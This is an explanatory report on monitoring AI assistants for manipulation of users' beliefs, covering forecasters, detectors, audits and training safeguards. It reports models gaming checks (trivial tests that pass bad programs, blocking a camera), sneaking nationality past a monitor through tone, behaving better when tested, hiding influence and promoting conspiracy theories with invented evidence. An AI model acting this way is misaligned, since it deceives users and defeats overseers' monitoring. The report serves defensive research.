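A monitoring system based on belief forecasts would send finished conversations to a forecaster separate from the assistant. The forecaster would estimate what each user believed at the start and how far the conversation moved them, and the system would flag the largest predicted shifts. People would then read the flagged conversations and judge whether the assistant informed or manipulated the user. Finally, the developer would survey a random sample of users to check the forecasts. The sample would have to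 include users whose conversations weren't flagged, or the developer would never find the shifts that the forecaster missed.

No developer is known to run such a system. The closest example is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest for their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The study found a severe potential to distort beliefs in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions.

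These ratings describe what a conversation could do to a user. Transcripts seldom show what the user came to believe, although 0.048 per cent contained signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got more thumbs-ups than average, so a company can't rely on unhappy users to report the problem.

### Flagging single conversations

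Suppose that forecasts correlate with actual shifts at 0.46, the best result in the PUPPET study, and that both follow bell curves. The system flags the 5 per cent of conversations with the largest predicted shifts towards a claim. Only about 22 per cent of the flagged conversations are then truly in the top 5 per cent. For 10,000 conversations, the numbers are roughly these:

| | Truly in the top 5% | Not in the top 5% | Total |
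|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 110 | 390 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 390 | 9,110 | 9,500 |

Picking 500 conversations at random would find about 25 of the largest shifts, and the forecaster finds more than four times as many. But nearly four in five of its flags are wrong, and it misses the same proportion of the largest shifts.

Some of the wrong flags are still useful. PUPPET found a standard deviation of 22 points, so a shift has to be about 36 points above average to be in the top 5 per cent. The mean shift in the flagged conversations is about 21 points above average, so many of the users in them did move a long way.

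Flagging fewer conversations doesn't make the flags more reliable in this sense. If the system flags only the top 1 per cent, about 11 per cent of the flagged conversations are truly in the top 1 per cent. If it flags the top 5 per cent, the correlation would have to be about 0.8 for half the flags to be right. A correlation that high may be unattainable, because people also move sliders for reasons that don't appear in the transcript.

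Even when a flag is correct, a reviewer has to work out why the user's belief changed, because many of the largest changes in ordinary use will come from good explanations.

Review also comes too late to help the user in the flagged conversation. Some systems warn the user directly instead. The notices that Smith and colleagues tested reduced the average movement towards the assistant's harmful aim from 15.3 points to 3.3. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a separate monitor that alerts users to manipulative replies as they appear. Among its 150 participants, recognising manipulation and resisting it did not always go together. The analysis was exploratory and the sample small, but the result suggests that a warning can inform someone without protecting them.

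### Averages and comparisons between versions

Forecasts are more useful for averages, because averaging reduces random error. Over 10,000 conversations, a random error of 20 points shrinks to 20/√10,000, or 0.2 points. But averaging doesn't remove bias, and three of the four PUPPET forecasters had a bias of 1 to 3 points. A predicted average shift of 2 points could therefore mean that users' beliefs didn't change.

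A developer can avoid some of this problem by randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant and comparing the same forecaster's results on both sets of conversations. With 10,000 conversations for each version, the random error in the difference is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28 points. That is small enough to detect a difference of one point, which was about the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

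But the bias cancels only if it is equal for both versions, and a change in how the assistant persuades could change the bias. Shen and colleagues found that Llama's forecasts were less accurate when the adviser had a harmful aim, because Llama overestimated the shifts. If a new version of an assistant became pushier in the same way, Llama would exaggerate the difference between versions. A forecaster that underestimates subtle influence might instead show no change when an assistant had become more manipulative.

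An average can also hide influence in opposite directions. If an assistant pushes half its users towards a claim and half away from it, the average shift may be zero. The developer therefore also has to look at the spread of the forecasts and at separate groups of users.

The user survey can correct the bias, but it has to be fairly large. Comparing forecasts with the answers of 1,600 users estimates the bias with a random error of 20/√1,600, or 0.5 points. Without forecasts, the developer would need about 1,940 answers to measure the average shift equally well, since the shifts have a standard deviation of 22. The forecasts therefore reduce the number of answers needed by only about a sixth. Their main advantage is that they cover every conversation, including those of users who never answer surveys, and can help the developer decide where to look more closely.

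Measuring a shift also requires asking users what they believe before the conversation, when nobody knows which subject they will raise. A developer comparing two randomly assigned versions of the assistant can skip the first question and compare users' average answers afterwards. This shows which version changes beliefs more, but not how much either one changes them. Measuring that requires a group who didn't use the assistant, like the people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* who received flip cards instead of talking to a model.

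### Reading tactics, effects or activations

A monitor can look for particular behaviours in the assistant's replies instead of predicting their effect. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors at Microsoft for eight kinds of behaviour, including claiming to have emotions, promising always to agree with the user, and asking the user to stay for the assistant's sake. A classifier that takes little compute screens each reply, and a language model examines only those that might contain the behaviour. On replies that a person had labelled, 86 per cent of the flags were correct and the system found 76 per cent of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours. On a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations, the screening cut calls to the language model by 97 per cent.

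These detectors seem far more accurate than belief forecasts, but their task is easier because they look for behaviours that appear in the text, such as an assistant claiming to feel lonely, rather than a change in the user's beliefs. The behaviours were also more common in the test replies than they are in ordinary conversations. Akpinar and colleagues warn that a single flag isn't evidence of harm, and suggest looking for repeated ones. In users' conversations with chatbots about delusional beliefs, an assistant that had just asked for the user's attachment was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply.

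A list of tactics is less useful if an assistant can find its own ways to influence people. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group's assistant was neutral, a second group's had a hidden aim to promote one of the harmful options, and a third group's had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

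The table shows the odds that a participant would rate the promoted option above the good one, as a multiple of the odds in the neutral group.

| Assistant | Purchases | Emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | 5.24 | 5.52 |
| Hidden aim and a list of tactics | 7.96 | 5.71 |

If 20 per cent of people with the neutral assistant preferred the harmful option, an odds ratio of 5.24 would raise that to about 57 per cent. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the list of tactics made the assistant more effective overall. An assistant could therefore be manipulative even if an auditor found no manipulative techniques in its instructions.

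The researchers could still identify strategies in the conversations, and both manipulative assistants had been told to consider the user's vulnerabilities and choose a strategy. But the result shows that an assistant with a hidden objective doesn't need anyone to supply the techniques. This and the weak correlation in PUPPET between existing manipulation detectors and belief shifts are good reasons not to rely on a list of tactics alone.

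Forecasts of belief shift don't depend on such a list, but they miss another kind of harm. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality by validating what they already believed. Suppose a user is 95 per cent sure that their colleagues are spying on them, and the assistant's agreement raises this to 97. A monitor that looks for large shifts would not flag the conversation, because the belief moved only 2 points. A detector for flattery or false confirmation is more likely to find it.

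A monitor can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, trained simple classifiers called probes to recognise from activations whether one person in a conversation had persuaded the other. The probes needed only about 100 training conversations for each outcome, all written by GPT-4o. In artificial conversations, they separated successful from unsuccessful persuasion perfectly by the second-last turn. In real conversations between people about giving to charity, they did best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate.

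The probes also made mistakes, such as raising the estimated probability of persuasion when someone refused to donate and then politely wished the other person a nice day. They measured whether persuasion had worked, not whether it was honest.

Jaipersaud and colleagues took the activations from a small Llama model that read the finished conversations, not from the persuader. Their probes can therefore analyse a transcript quickly, but they provide no evidence about what an assistant is trying to do. Probes on the assistant's own activations might provide some. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work in which probes detected deceptive intent, and says that probes often work earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text. But using them requires access to the model's internals, which most outside auditors of commercial assistants lack.

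### Auditing for hidden intentions

Two studies from 2026 tested whether auditors can detect a hidden intention from an assistant's replies. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had small models write replies, half of which contained one of ten kinds of hidden intention, such as promoting a product or inventing a consensus. The intention was always fairly obvious. Other models then judged the replies, given either a description of the intention to look for or only a general instruction to look for manipulation.

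| Judge | False alarms, told what to look for | Missed, told what to look for | False alarms, not told | Missed, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the hidden intentions and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the harmless replies. Some of these flags may be correct, since a reply can contain an intention other than the one the researchers planted. GPT-5.4, the newest judge, wasn't clearly better than the others. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer still and might do better.

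The error rates matter more when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 0.076 per cent of conversations are manipulative, the rate at which Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort beliefs, and that the judge is GPT-4.1 with a description of what to look for. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 67 and wrongly flag nearly 10,000, so only one flag in 150 would be right. A second judge with the same error rates would improve this to about one in 18, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. (The two studies used different kinds of conversation, so this is only an illustration.)

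An auditor can do better by judging many replies from the same assistant together. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered everyday moral questions, such as what to do when a cashier gives you too much change. Amram removed any answer that looked suspicious.

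To detect the intention, Amram used a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant. The base model calculated how likely each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a description of an ordinary one. For an answer x, the evidence is

log P(x | harmful description) − log P(x | ordinary description)

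A positive number means the answer is more likely under the harmful description. At +0.7, it is about twice as likely. One answer is usually weak evidence, so Amram added up the numbers for 30 answers. The total was higher for a set from the secretly harmful model than for a set from the ordinary one 94 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. GPT-4.1, asked directly which instructions had produced the answers, scored 48 per cent.

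This is encouraging for audits of a whole assistant, but the auditor has to describe the suspected intention in advance. The intention also came from a written instruction rather than from training. Amram reports that the signal persisted in a second model trained on the first one's outputs, which is some evidence that the method can detect a trait acquired through training. But copying another model's outputs is different from developing an aim in pursuit of a reward. All 30 answers also came from a model with the same intention. If an assistant manipulates only a few vulnerable users, like the one trained by Williams and colleagues, a random sample of its answers would contain much weaker evidence.

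### The privacy cost

Akpinar and colleagues designed their detectors to assess only the assistant's replies, partly to limit the detectors' use of what users write. They also suggest testing detectors on artificial or public conversations, so that staff don't routinely read private ones. A belief monitor can't protect privacy this way, because it has to estimate what the user believed at the start. Pohl and colleagues found that models couldn't predict people's final views without their initial ones. The monitor would therefore create records of what people think about politics, their health or their marriage, including beliefs they never stated directly.

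Sharma and colleagues limited the intrusion by using an Anthropic tool that groups conversations and summarises each group, so that researchers see patterns instead of raw transcripts. Anthropic's *enabling independent research* reports that three outside institutions have since used the tool to study Claude. Summaries work well for averages, which current forecasts also measure best. But a reviewer who sees only summaries can't check whether a particular flag was right.

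Privacy rules also restricted Sharma and colleagues to single conversations. A monitor with the same restriction would miss an assistant that shifted a user's belief by 2 points a week for several months. Detecting this would require linking the user's conversations and keeping a history of their beliefs, which is much more intrusive than reading a single conversation.

### Tests before release

Testing an assistant before release avoids most of these privacy problems, because the users are volunteers or simulations. But Akpinar and colleagues point out that a finite set of tests can't cover everything that happens after release. Google DeepMind (2026) similarly warns in its research on harmful manipulation that behaviour in a controlled laboratory study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

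A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would with ordinary users. If it does, a low predicted influence before release is weak evidence that the assistant is safe. Training an assistant against its monitor can teach it to conceal its influence, which is a reason to keep the monitor out of training.

A developer can check for such a gap by running the same forecaster on test conversations and on conversations after release. If the predicted shifts are larger after release, the tests may have missed something. The difference could also arise because real users ask different questions and hold different beliefs from the people in the tests. Before concluding that the assistant behaves differently, the developer should compare test and post-release conversations that cover similar topics and involve users with similar starting views, and survey some of those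 users.

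## Whether a tool for detecting influence can be turned into a tool for persuasion

A forecaster that flags replies likely to change a user's mind could also help someone choose those replies on purpose. Researchers call technology with both beneficial and harmful applications dual-use, and several groups that study AI persuasion apply the term to their own work. The argument that a protective forecaster is also a harmful one has four steps:

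1. A good forecaster can rank possible replies by how far each would move a user's belief.
2. A ranking is all anyone needs to pick the most persuasive reply, or to train an assistant to write it.
3. Reversing the sign of a penalty on predicted influence turns the penalty into a reward.
4. Therefore, anyone who builds the protective tool also builds the harmful one.

The first three steps of the argument are largely right, but the conclusion is too strong because it doesn't account for what persuaders can already do and what else they need.

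### Ranking replies

A forecaster of belief change can be useful to a persuader even if it isn't very accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues made two open models almost a third more persuasive just by using a reward model to choose among the models' drafts.

Research on forecasting can help persuaders even when the forecasts are poor. *Change My View?* (2026) studied a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds and award a badge to anyone who succeeds. Two Llama models forecast the outcomes, and even after rescaling, their forecasts scored slightly worse than the reference forecast. But the study found that replies conceding a point or showing empathy won more badges, while replies challenging the other person's assumptions won fewer. A persuader could use that pattern without forecasting individual conversations, although it is only a correlation and language models did most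 of the labelling.

The ranking of persuaders has to hold for real people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* tested six persuaders on three simulated listeners. Five of the persuaders were leading language models, and the sixth only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Two of the listeners were language models playing a person, and the repeating persuader ranked first with one and second with the other. It ranked last with the third listener, whose beliefs followed explicit rules for weighing evidence. An assistant trained against the role-playing models might therefore learn to repeat itself, which is unlikely to work on people. More realistic simulated listeners would correct this fault, which would help both auditors and anyone training a persuader.

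### Reversing a penalty

In the investing example, a penalty of 0.1 times the size of d̂ gave the enthusiastic draft a reward of 5.2 and the plain draft 5.8. If a programmer types a plus sign instead of a minus, the rewards become 8.8 and 6.2, and training favours the enthusiastic draft. This reversed penalty would reward movement in any direction, so it wouldn't train the assistant to steer users towards one particular fund. A persuader would instead reward movement towards a chosen belief, which the same forecaster can predict.

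OpenAI researchers once made this kind of sign error. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early language model, on people's ratings of its text. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people would rate lowest. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the penalty for drifting from natural language, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the process.

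King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes a drug company that made a similar reversal deliberately. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had drug-discovery software that penalised toxicity. For a talk on misuse at an arms control conference in Switzerland, the company's researchers made the software reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 highly toxic molecules. Nobody physically made any of them. The researchers said that in decades of using computers to improve health, they had never thought of this kind of misuse.

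In both cases, people had built a measure of what they wanted to avoid, and reversing it took little or no extra work. A persuasive reply can be used as soon as the model writes it, whereas someone still has to synthesise a dangerous molecule. But persuasion also requires people who will listen, and in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, an assistant with a covert political aim rarely had a chance to bring up its subject.

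Accidental reversals are easier to prevent than deliberate ones. A sign error can only train an assistant to seek influence if the forecast is part of the reward, so a developer can prevent this accident by using the forecast only for monitoring.

### How much a forecaster adds to what persuaders have

Persuaders can already collect the data they need. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to talk to chatbots and rate their agreement, and a well-funded campaign could do the same. A shop can see which replies lead to sales without asking about beliefs. The dual-use argument is therefore weaker when applied to rich organisations than to everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their method could let people with limited computing power build persuasive systems without the safeguards of the big commercial models. A ready-made forecaster would also save those people the cost of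 collecting training conversations.

Defenders could choose a measure that is less useful to persuaders. A score based on distance from the truth, like the one Abdulhai and colleagues used, is little help to someone trying to win a vote on a question with no agreed answer. But reversing the score's sign would reward an assistant for misinforming people. The score also depends on estimates of what the listener believes, which a persuader could use directly, so it is safer to share only if those estimates stay private.

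The best reason to build forecasters anyway is that defenders can't measure an assistant's effect on beliefs without modeling it. Shen and colleagues argue that safety work should audit this effect as well as the assistant's tactics. Defenders could survey users instead, but surveys can't cover every conversation.

With today's accuracy, a forecaster may be more useful to a persuader than to a reviewer. In the earlier calculations, a correlation of 0.46 gave a persuader choosing among drafts nearly half of the possible gain, while nearly four in five of a reviewer's flags were wrong. The comparison is rough, but a persuader can benefit from a small average advantage over thousands of replies, while a reviewer has to judge individual conversations.

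### AI that argues for or against conspiracy theories

Persuasion can also correct false beliefs. If true claims were easier to argue for than false ones, more persuasive assistants might leave people better informed overall. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

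Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. A fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false. The AI was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

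| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

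The first three rows come from separate experiments, and the last three from the fourth. When the AI was free to lie, arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage in average effect, but it produced more of the very large changes. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for it. The standard safeguards on GPT-4o made little difference, since the model tried to promote the theory 97 per cent of the time with or without them.

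Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds but barely changed its ability to argue against them. In about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was told to promote a theory, it didn't, and it often argued the other side once it began presenting facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did promote the theory, its effect was still only 64 per cent of the standard model's.

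Costello and colleagues tested the accurate version of GPT-4o in a separate experiment, rather than randomly assigning people to the accurate or unrestricted version. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those who talked to the standard version. But the effect of arguing against the theories hardly changed, so the age difference probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

The fourth experiment also included GPT-5.2, which mostly did not promote the theories even when it was permitted to lie. When instructed to promote a theory, it argued against it in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6 per cent. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

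After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have misled them, and GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the correction came immediately and the correcting model had the full conversation and the persuader's instructions. People misled by a real campaign would rarely get such help.

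The effects on what people said they would share were less symmetrical. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Hearing the case against a theory reduced the proportion who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Hearing the case for it raised that proportion by at most 8.8 points across the models, and that increase could be due to chance.

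The standard GPT-4o's corrections and its conspiracy arguments would both have exceeded a 10-point limit on belief shifts, since each moved people by about 12 points. An instruction about accuracy separated the two uses without any forecast of belief shifts, and it preserved most of the benefit of correcting false beliefs.

Accuracy isn't enough to prevent misleading arguments, however. Even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations where GPT-4o had to be truthful, promoting the theory raised belief by 5.1 points. An AI can do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which checking each claim separately won't expose. An instruction to be accurate also won't stop operators who set out to mislead people, because they will leave it out. Refusals like GPT-5.2's can stop a customer from misusing a model, but they don't stop its developer from changing the model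 or the customer from choosing another one.

### Open release or restricted access

Much of the relevant material is already public. Shen and colleagues have released the PUPPET dataset, and Hackenburg and colleagues have released their code and replication materials. The simulated listener that followed explicit rules has a licence that lets anyone reuse it. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) published 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and four AI models. The records include each person's personality scores, how much they thought their opinion had changed and whether they had struggled to pay their bills. Researchers could use that information to protect vulnerable people, but a persuader could also use it to find them. The paper lists predicting persuasion as one of the dataset's uses.

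Public data lets outsiders check a company's claims about its assistant. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) acknowledges that its findings on persuasion and sycophancy could help manipulators, but concludes that its method is mainly useful for diagnosing hidden influence. That judgement is easier to accept for a modest set of test conversations than for a trained forecaster, which a persuader can immediately use to rank drafts. The dataset that Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model is about 54 times the size of PUPPET, so PUPPET is better suited to testing forecasters than to training a strong one.

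After the toxicity exercise, the researchers recommended offering models through a controlled online service, with code and data available on request. Such a service would restrain persuaders only if it also limited what they could submit. Choosing among 12 drafts at each turn of a seven-turn conversation takes 84 forecasts, while auditing a finished conversation takes one. The service could therefore accept only finished conversations and return averages for large groups. A persuader could still use it to compare two scripts, but not to choose the next reply to a particular user.

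The main drawback of restricting access is that only the companies running the assistants would have the best forecasters. A reasonable compromise is to publish test data and methods, and to restrict access to trained forecasters while still letting independent auditors use them.

### Who holds the forecast

A developer that earns money from advertising has the means and a motive to misuse forecasts of how replies change users' beliefs. It already holds the conversations, it can test replies on its own users, and it may run the monitor meant to detect manipulation. The harmful aims in PUPPET, such as selling products and making users dependent, would benefit an assistant's owner. A reviewer who works for the owner may find it hard to object to influence that brings in revenue.

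A political client usually has to rent a model or adapt an open one, and then find an audience, but the potential reward is large. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods they studied would shift people who initially disagreed with a policy by 26.5 points. They also warn that organisations with privileged access to the best training methods could gain a substantial advantage in shaping public opinion.

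A government can both regulate persuasion and engage in it. An assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute approved the research in which Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model, and the results have helped the public understand the risk. But a government could use the same measurements to promote its own policies, and the law might restrict only some of those uses.

Users have the least reason to misuse a forecast about their own beliefs. A program on a user's device could scan the assistant's replies and warn when one is likely to change the user's beliefs, without the record of those beliefs ever leaving the device. At today's accuracy, many of the warnings would be wrong. Putting trained forecasters on users' devices also conflicts with restricting access to them, because anyone could copy one and use it to choose more persuasive replies.

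## Safeguards and the failures each one addresses

Restricting who holds a forecaster doesn't make it safe to use. Even in careful hands, five things can go wrong:

1. The forecast becomes the target, and training favours whatever moves people.
2. The assistant exploits the forecaster's errors, so its predicted influence falls while its real influence does not.
3. A reward for accurate forecasts favours influence, because predictable users are easier to forecast.
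4. A restraint on influence blocks honest information.
5. The assistant learns to hide its influence from the monitor.

No safeguard deals fully with all five, and some of the safeguards interfere with each other.

### Giving no credit for changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to train a system so that it gains nothing by changing a person's mind. They start from a causal diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. For an assistant that earns reward from user ratings, two paths lead from a reply to the reward:

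reply → quality of the help → rating

reply → user's beliefs → rating

A reply can affect its rating directly or by changing the user's beliefs. Ordinary training gives credit for both effects, while a path-specific objective gives credit only for the direct one. To calculate this objective, the developer estimates the rating the reply would have received if the user's beliefs had developed as they would have after some default reply.

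In the investing example, the enthusiastic draft scored 7, and the forecaster predicted that it would raise the user's belief from 40 to 58. The plain draft scored 6, and the forecaster predicted a rise to 42. Suppose every 10 points of belief add one point to the score, because people who like an idea also like advice in favour of it. If we hold the belief at 40, the enthusiastic draft loses 1.8 points and scores 5.2, while the plain draft loses 0.2 and scores 5.8. Training now favours the plain draft.

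A penalty of 0.1 for each point of predicted shift gives the same totals. But the two methods differ when an honest answer is unwelcome. If a warning lowers the user's belief from 40 to 10, and the disappointed user rates it 3 points lower as a result, the penalty subtracts another 3 points. The path-specific objective restores the 3 lost points because it excludes the effect of the belief change on the rating.

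Farquhar and colleagues intend the method for "delicate" parts of the world, where it is hard to say what outcome would be best and deliberate influence can easily do harm. They suggest political beliefs as an example. In their simplest experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point, and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short one. The ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent values each move as if the person were still in the way, so it has no reason to move them and takes the long path. It can still respond to where the person is, so it takes the short path if they end up in the river by accident.

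The second experiment used the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, in which a recommender does better when its users become more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues tried three ways of estimating how users' interests would have developed anyway. All three slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

However, interests also changed under a recommender that picked articles at random, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to influence people is enough only if the remaining influence is harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. They think political views may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. Someone asking about an illness they just learned of is probably easier to sway by accident.

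The method is also hard to apply to real conversations. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments can't separate the effects of the two paths without further assumptions. The developer would need a simulated user, and the assistant could learn to exploit the simulation's errors.

A larger problem for assistants is that a lot of good advice works by changing beliefs. An explanation of why antibiotics don't cure colds helps the user only if it changes what they think, and a path-specific objective doesn't reward the assistant for that. The method is therefore better suited to beliefs that a developer shouldn't try to influence, such as how to vote, than to matters of fact.

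### Short horizons with foresighted approval

Some influence takes several messages, as when an assistant builds trust before making a recommendation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a thumbs-up at the end also reinforces the earlier messages. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this effect by giving each step only

reward now + an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

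In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the overseer makes the estimate without seeing what happens next. The assistant can still learn to plan ahead, but training reinforces only the plans that make sense to the overseer. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
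|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very easy tests, and bad programs that pass them | Programs that do better on independent tests |
| Remove the applicant's nationality from a loan application, then decide using only the edited text | To signal nationality through the tone of the text | To decide without using nationality |
| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | To block the camera and push in two | To push in one |

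The first two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024, and had only two steps. The third was a toy world on a grid.

The loan task is the most relevant to monitoring. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the monitor, but its decisions became much worse when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications. In one case it described identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model triggered the monitor just as rarely and scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

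In one run of this experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The model still conveyed nationality only through tone. The researchers think it was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to get information past a monitor, but not that the penalty taught it to.

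MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that takes only one reply, and Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example. They also show that a MONA agent still has an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval. If that person is the user, a flattering reply can earn approval. An overseer who isn't part of the conversation and can check claims is harder to influence. MONA also doesn't prevent manipulation spread over ten messages if the developer treats the whole conversation as one step.

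The approval also can't depend on results. When the researchers based approval on a frozen model's loan decision from the edited text, the trained model learned to signal nationality to the frozen one. A developer would make the same mistake by having a simulated user finish the conversation and using the resulting belief shift as the approval.

MONA therefore conflicts with another remedy for sycophancy. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters a simulated outcome of the advice before they rate it. A rater who sees the outcome is less likely to reward flattery that ends badly. But the assistant can then earn reward by influencing what happens after its reply, which MONA is meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to judge advice in advance and deal with flattery in other ways.

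An assistant trained with MONA won't learn good strategies that its overseers don't recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning that move, because the foresight behind it surprised humans. Partly for this reason, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. Models have become much more capable since then, so that advice may be out of date. Nobody appears to have trained a conversational assistant with MONA and measured what happened to users' beliefs.

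### Keeping the monitor out of training

The simplest way to avoid teaching an assistant behaviour its monitor can't detect is never to train on the monitor's output. This means keeping its forecasts out of the reward and not using them to filter training examples. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect.

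Choosing between finished models also creates this pressure. Suppose a company trains 20 equally influential versions of an assistant, and the forecaster's bias varies between versions with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the company releases the version with the lowest predicted influence, it will look, on average, 1.87 points less influential than it is. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved users by less than that in Velez and colleagues' field experiment.

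A developer who trains an assistant on one forecaster's predictions can keep a second forecaster, built on a different model, only for checking. If the first one's forecasts fall during training and the second one's don't, the assistant has probably learned to exploit the first. But the second forecaster gradually becomes less independent, because every change the developer makes in response to its forecasts favours assistants that score well on it.

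The main drawback is that the developer can't use its best detector to fix the problems it detects. Monitoring also takes computing power. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its most capable models during reinforcement learning adds about 20 per cent to the computing they need. That system examines every fragment of text and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. A forecaster that read a sample of finished conversations would probably need far less computing power.

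The case for this safeguard rests on reasoning and on experiments like the loan task. Nobody seems to have trained two assistants, only one of them against a belief monitor, and compared how well the monitor worked on each.

### Checking forecasts against real users

A held-out survey asks a random sample of users what they believe and keeps their answers out of training. YouTube already does this with its satisfaction ratings. A fuller version might resemble Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation. The researchers measured people's attitudes, randomly assigned them to one of two AI conditions or to a comparison without AI, and measured their attitudes again. They also recorded people's behavior and debriefed them at the end.

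A survey like this can reveal that an assistant is exploiting the forecaster. Suppose the forecasts matched users' answers on average before a round of training. Afterwards, the average forecast is a shift of 2 points, but users report an average shift of 5. With 1,600 answers before and 1,600 after, the random error in that 3-point gap is about 0.7 points, so the developer can be fairly sure the gap is real. A gap of 1 point could easily be chance. Halving the random error would take four times as many answers.

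Surveys also help against hidden influence, because they don't depend on the transcript. An assistant can word its replies so that nothing looks suspicious, but if the replies change users' beliefs, their survey answers will still change.

Surveys of users' beliefs are poor at detecting an assistant that has made its users predictable, because its forecasts would match the survey results very well. To notice this, the developer has to compare the spread of users' beliefs with the spread among people who used a different assistant. The people who answer surveys may also differ from those who don't.

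### Combining truth-based scores with limits on tactics

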